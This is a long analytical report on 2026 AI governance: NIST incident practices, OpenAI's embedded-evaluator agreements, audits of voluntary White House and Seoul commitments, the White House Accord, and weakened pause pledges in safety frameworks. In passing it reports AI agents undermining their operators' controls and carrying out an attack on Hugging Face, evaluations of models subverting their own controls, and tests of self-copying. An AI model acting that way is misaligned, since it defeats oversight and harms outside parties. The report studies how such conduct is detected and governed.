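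On 16 October 2026, NIST and two national security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They apply when an agent undermines its operator's controls without being instructed to. ExecutiveGov describes five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notify the government.

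These practices are closely relevant to the events of that summer. Confirming containment before resuming tests in July might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI had also understood what its agents were doing. But the practices are voluntary, and a company that ignored its own warning signs could also ignore the government's advice.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Its members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union. They were very unequal, and according to the Centre for Future Generations, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes have also done.

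The network still meets. In 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing agents, and in 2026 the British institute reported on meetings in February and July, the second in Seoul, where members worked on best practice for evaluations. Shared methods are useful because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach different conclusions, and the developer can then quote the more favorable one. But agreeing on methods doesn't give any member the right to access a model.

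In July 2026 two members, the British institute and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber capabilities were behind those of the leading closed American models. Because Kimi K3 has open weights, anyone can download and test it without its developer's permission. Two months later, the British institute had to wait for permission to test American models.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

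On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access, matching a promise from Anthropic. On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. Their staff work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal from September.

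The agreements differ considerably in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI will give them selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, but it can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

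Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules on conversations are stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

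Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw text in which the models reason before answering. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team.

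Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can redact non-public information and forbids publishing any results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn of a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model without the public finding out. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it, so readers will know roughly where the gaps are.

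METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can examine checkpoints and records from that run and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two organisations are still negotiating a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

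Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not a public assessment of their safety.

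None of this amounts to employee-level access, and Transluce calls its own access "not comparable". Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and needed approval to talk to staff. She said people inside a company "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

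This fairly answers the complaint that a first attempt is imperfect, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Transluce also hopes to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That would come closer to addressing whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a question thezvi thinks all four agreements miss.

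By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could discuss the limits publicly because it had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions.

Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access came first and prompted Altman's. METR also had a longer record of reviewing Anthropic's work. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of the company's risk reports, as well as the exercise on its internal monitoring. These reviews let an outsider challenge Anthropic's reasoning in public, and OpenAI's four agreements don't clearly provide for anything similar. But reviewing a company's report is different from choosing what to investigate inside the company.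 A fair comparison of the two embedded programmes would need Anthropic's terms in as much detail as Transluce has given for OpenAI's.

### Dependence on the companies under review

Critics object that an evaluator cannot judge a company freely if the company controls its access. This problem remains even when the company does not pay the evaluator. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it could not do most of them without the free model access it receives from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. If an evaluator embarrasses a developer, the developer may choose a less critical one next time.

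METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of this objection. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices after the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and, after two more invitations, six in total. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

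The investigators' report exposed the scale of the attack and OpenAI's failure to keep its agents isolated from one another. OpenAI continued to work with METR afterwards and gave it one of the four agreements in November. If dependence had made METR timid, the timidity would probably have shown in this report.

Dependence may still have limited what the investigators could find out. They had only six days, which is very little time for an incident on that scale, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

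OpenAI could have offered more time, but the logs would still have been too long for three people to read. Even a well-funded regulator with a search warrant would have needed AI to help read them. Evaluators would still lack reliable tools for checking what large groups of agents have done, even if they were fully independent.

Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since an evaluator who has seen a company's training methods could take them to a competitor. This risk justifies confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival. It is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may interview.

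Some of the terms have improved. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have weakened their conclusions. They negotiated that term when OpenAI badly needed credible outsiders to vouch for it, and a developer under less pressure could refuse it.

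## Voluntary promises and whether companies keep them

OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the White House Accord, one of several voluntary promises AI companies have made to governments. Rost thinks such promises, however weak their design, are what actually governs the most capable systems.

### Principles, policies, commitments and contracts

A principle describes how people ought to behave without specifying who will do what. In January 2017, AI researchers at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. A developer could sincerely endorse that principle, release a model after a week of testing, and argue that it had cut no corners.

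A company policy, such as a safety framework, is a rule that a company sets for itself. Managers can discipline staff who ignore it, but the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

A public commitment is a promise to people outside the company, such as a government or the public, and a company that breaks it risks losing their trust.

A contract gives a particular party the right to go to court. If a developer agrees to warn a hospital within two days about any fault in its model and waits a month, the hospital can sue. The hospital's patients usually cannot, because the developer made no agreement with them.

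Governments accept public commitments partly because they can get them much faster than laws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that commitments let companies try different methods and follow the same practices in countries with different laws. But a company can sign and then do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways outsiders cannot verify. Even a willing company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on its rivals, such as establishing a common way of labelling AI-made images.

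### How to tell whether a promise can be checked

An outsider can check a promise if it names a specific act, sets a date and produces public evidence. If the act is vague, the company and its critics will disagree about what it promised. If there is no date, a company that has done nothing can claim it is still working on the promise. And if the evidence is private, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

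In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in their AI systems. The promise named an act, but not very precisely, and set no deadline. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year later, found that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, thought that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably kept the promise. Keeping it does produce public evidence, because companies have to publicise a bounty to attract reports.

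The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise has all three properties, since the published framework is itself the evidence. But a company could have met this part of the commitments by publishing two vague pages on time.

In the 2026 White House Accord, companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their safety controls were "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This promise is fairly specific, but it doesn't require a company to publish the auditor's name or findings, and the Accord set no date for it.

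### The 2023 commitments and their audit

Companies signed the 2023 White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

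The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best released models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, a company that never built such a model had promised very little. The September text was stricter for smaller developers, because it covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. All the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

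Wang and colleagues audited all 16 companies using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the eight commitments. For example, a commitment on risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

The audit used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports could not affect a score. The researchers searched each company's reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. When a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until everyone agreed.

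Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13.3%). Apple had joined a forum on AI safety standards, reported its model's capabilities, and taken some steps on safety research and privacy. It had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before.

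The average score was 52% according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract, and 53% according to a preprint of the same paper. Performance differed widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
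| Attack their own models to expose weaknesses (red teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the abstract, companies average 17% on the commitment to protect model weights, and 11 score zero. In the preprint's detailed tables, Palantir gets all three points for this commitment, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Those points would also raise the overall average by about 0.6 percentage points, which may explain why one version gives 52% and the other 53%.

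The overall average also depends on how many indicators the researchers gave each commitment. Public reporting has seven and bounties have two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much. If all eight commitments counted equally, the preprint's average would fall from 53% to 49%.

### What a zero or a one means

A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept part of a promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A detailed public account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators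 on weights, so others could probably reveal more without harming their security.

Eight companies scored zero on bounties. A failure to disclose is less likely to explain these zeros than those on other commitments, because companies have good reason to advertise a bounty. Some may still be due to poor documentation. Salesforce, for instance, has a bounty programme and cited it as evidence of compliance, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

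Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them. A company that mostly uses other developers' models, for example, has few weights of its own to protect. The same mismatch raised some companies' scores on another commitment. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

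A score of one can mean less than it appears to, because the researchers deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Every company met the indicator on joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

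OpenAI's perfect score for red teaming shows how much this method can miss. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024. A whistleblower told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". The audit could not consider this because OpenAI had not published it. Even if it had, a yes-or-no question about whether a company tests its models would not show that the testing was rushed.

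Other reviewers reached similar conclusions by different methods. A year after the first seven companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red teaming, labelling and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. He found a clearer failure at Microsoft and Meta, which did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

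None of this shows that the promises caused the companies' behavior. The audit has no scores from before July 2023 and includes no companies that declined to sign. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway, because capabilities attract customers.

### Why early signatories and Forum members scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The two comparisons largely overlap because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early did not by itself produce a high score, though one company is weak evidence.

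Membership in the Forum may itself have raised companies' scores. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep their commitments, and its members can copy one another's methods. Its four founding members averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, scored 67% each. One would expect this pattern if membership helps but takes time to work.

It is also what one would expect if the companies that already cared most about safety had founded the Forum. Both groups of signatories had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories lead because their existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The White House commitments were about frontier generative models, which were the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic but a smaller part of the business at Adobe or Salesforce, and companies at the frontier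 also had more to report.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. One indicator gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies earned that point largely through membership in the Frontier Model Forum. But it is only one point out of 30, and without it the gap would still be more than 30 percentage points.

Selection probably explains most of this, since the Forum and the commitments began in the same month and the Forum's members were already the leading developers. A better test would compare how scores changed between June 2023 and the end of 2024 for the signatories and for developers that had not signed, such as Mistral and xAI.

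### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They were a more international group than the White House signatories, and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments. The eight promises were meant to improve risk management, increase accountability, and provide enough transparency for outsiders to follow what the companies were doing.

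There is less evidence on compliance with the Seoul commitments than with the 2023 ones. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Even if all twelve had signed at Seoul, four of the original 16 signatories would have done neither. The count covers the whole year, so it doesn't show how many companies met the February deadline.

A published framework is not necessarily a good one. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework, but ranked last of twelve developers for risk governance in the 2025 grading.

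The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to write a framework, because a public deadline is hard to ignore and several signatories had not published a framework before. They do not explain all of the frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023.

Anthropic has made its compliance easier to follow by keeping a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul and the White House, and what it has done to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same, but note that such a page records the company's own view of its conduct. The approach costs little, so expense is a weak reason not to adopt it.

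### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

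Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
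- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The design is sensible because each layer checks the one before it. For example, a separate team with the power to overrule OpenAI's responders might have acted on the early warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the Accord does not support doing so immediately.

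Existing law may still give the promise some force. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might face a similar inquiry. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the government's AI task force, so he will be well placed to know what the companies have promised. But because a deception case punishes false statements, it would do little against a company that openly admitted it was behind schedule.

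Competition law could make the Accord harder to carry out. The signatories promised to meet regularly and set common safety standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. The firm notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord had no dates for its first two months, until members of the AI task force met company representatives on 3 December and announced some. CNA (2026) reports the terms, with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, listed in place of xAI.

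By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "committed" to the standards, but say only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

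Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because from 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no date for finishing an audit. There is also no date for having the controls fully in place, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

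Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This could help the companies agree on common standards, but it puts an industry body between the government and the companies it wants to hold to their promises. Nvidia and xAI were not on Felstead's 2025 list of the Forum's members, so it is unclear how they will take part.

### Does the Accord learn from the audit?

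In their audit, Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, tailored to the companies that make them, and verifiable by the public. The Accord partly follows the first two recommendations but mostly does not address the third.

A precise commitment states its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 text, in which companies made promises such as "protecting children". It commits companies to an auditor, an internal team and a board committee, most of which now have a date. It is easy to check whether these exist, but harder to judge the quality of their work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. One company could hire a large team to examine its training runs while another paid a consultant to read its policies, and both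 could claim to have kept the promise.

The Accord is also better targeted. It is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, so no company without models has to promise to protect model weights. But all six signatories made the same commitments, although Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and OpenAI from models. Crowell & Moring add that many more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and it is uncertain whether any of the others will adopt the Accord. Promises can be more tailored than this. In 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, for example, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

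The Accord falls short on public verification. The auditor and the internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a duty to publish what they find. The December schedule explicitly requires companies to announce only their process for putting controls in place. Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what it had done and what it would have done anyway. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but nobody has asked for one.

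Without such a report, it will be hard to tell whether the Accord changed anything. Many developers already had internal safety teams when they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised access for outside evaluators before the Accord, so if they appointed external safety auditors, that would be weak evidence of its influence. If Nvidia or xAI appointed its first external safety auditor in the last days of December, the Accord would be a much more likely reason.

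## Promises to pause development

In the White House Accord, companies agreed to check their own controls. Several of them had earlier made a more demanding promise in their safety frameworks, to stop training or releasing a model if their safeguards were not ready for it. The leading developers had weakened these promises by the summer of 2026, but within months OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work.

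### How a safety framework works

A framework consists of if-then rules, which say that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have a certain protection in place. Anthropic published one of the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a good example of the older, stricter kind of framework.

The rules are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people who have a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

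Anthropic then had to test whether a model had reached a threshold. It had to run a full round of tests after six months of improvements to a model, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The testers had to use versions without safety training, because a thief or a clever user might get round that training. They also had to give those versions the tools a realistic attacker would have. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having passed it.

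A model past the weapons threshold needed two sets of safeguards. One limited what users could get out of the model. The other protected its weights from criminals, terrorists and most other hackers, though not from a government that specifically targeted Anthropic.

If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It also promised not to train another model of equal or greater ability in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was the name of the stricter safeguards. The chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, then informed the board.

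Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers for weapons content. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the policy required the filters for release.

In the same month, however, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the change did not much affect the risk. Even if that is right, a company that writes its own standard can relax it just when it has to meet it.

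### The race as a payoff problem

A pledge to pause can be unconditional, so that it holds whatever rivals do, or conditional, so that it holds only if rivals meet some condition, such as pausing too. To see why the difference matters, suppose that companies A and B must each choose to pause or continue. Each outcome is scored with a pair of numbers, A's first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
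|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose that any company that continues is certain to lose 2 as a penalty. A then gets 2 from continuing if B pauses and −1 if B continues. Pausing still gives A 3 or 0, so pausing is now the better choice in either case. If the penalty were not certain, it would change A's best choice only if its probability were more than one half, because continuing without a penalty is worth exactly 1 more than pausing.

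A conditional pledge can work without any penalty, but only if each company can check on the other. Suppose company A promises to pause for as long as company B does. If A can see what B is doing and respond at once, B gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, so it pauses. If A cannot see what B is doing, B can announce a pause, continue in secret and get 4.

Partial checking may be enough to deter cheating. If A has a probability q of catching B in time and resuming its own work, B can expect 4 − 3q from cheating, which is less than the 3 it gets from pausing when q is above one third. B needs the same ability to check on A. If neither can check, both have good reason to continue development, whether or not they have pledged to pause.

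In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a larger race. Developers in the model either work safely or cut corners, and they tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. Cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster that destroys the gains. Punishing everyone who cut corners sometimes left society worse off, because in some races the extra speed was worth the risk. Society did better when developers could choose whether to commit to safety and only those who broke a commitment were punished.

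The model assumes a short race and requires someone to detect and punish broken commitments. It therefore supports enforceable promises, which AI developers have not made, since breaking their frameworks carries no penalty of its own.

Both models also leave things out. The numbers in the two-company example cover only the companies' own interests, and a company that feared a catastrophe would rate continuing alone at less than 4. Reputation may also matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Losing recruits would work like the penalty in the example. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience,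 and a company would give up far more by pausing than by adopting most of the practices a recruit might name.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy described a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations contain the most demanding safeguards, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

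Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce in one year as much AI progress as two years would bring at the 2018–2024 pace.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
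- If strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

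Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause is that, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before a rival had forced it to choose.

Anthropic gives three further reasons. The first is that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The second is that American politics had turned against regulation. The third is that a company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

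The last of these reasons is a serious difficulty, because promising to wait for a safeguard that is impossible means promising to stop indefinitely. Ambiguity is a weaker reason, since the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when in doubt. Anthropic argues that ambiguous results will not persuade rivals or governments to act. That explains why the promise failed to spread, but it does not justify Anthropic in abandoning it.

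In exchange for the weaker promise, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, treat the old policy as containing a real commitment to pause. A LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* centered on an early description of if-then commitments, which promised delay "if needed" but also discussed escape clauses. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but considers doing so openly more honest than quietly breaking them later.

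### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers made their safeguards depend on their rivals before Anthropic did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month was stricter as written, because it called for development to stop if a model reached the highest risk level.

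The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that all four companies had since "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", some by adding conditions about competitors. Stuart Russell, one of its graders, said that companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with matching safety measures.

Even an unconditional pledge needs someone with the authority to carry it out. If executives have the last word, a framework protects outsiders only as long as the executives want it to. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

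### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers preparation for dangers to humanity as a whole, such as loss of control. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance graded each domain, using public material and a survey that companies could fill in. Future of Life Institute gives the results:

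| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition, and Meta's had risen from a D. Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI came first. The graders still wanted Anthropic to return to its earlier position on pausing development.

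Mistral, which came last, objects that the index does not suit the way it develops AI. It publishes open models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV. The objection is partly valid, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or filter the requests they make to it. But it can still test a model before publishing it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish open models, and all three scored higher.

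Missing information is a bigger problem for the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and took the bottom four places. They may have lost marks for things they do in private, but companies with little to report may also choose not to reply. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

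The graders could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot reproduce a score. The institute is also not neutral about pauses, since it organised the 2023 letter that called for one. These limitations matter more for a judgment such as "entirely inadequate" than for the finding on pledges, which readers can check against the companies' own policies. A grade also does not certify that a company's models behave safely in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out.

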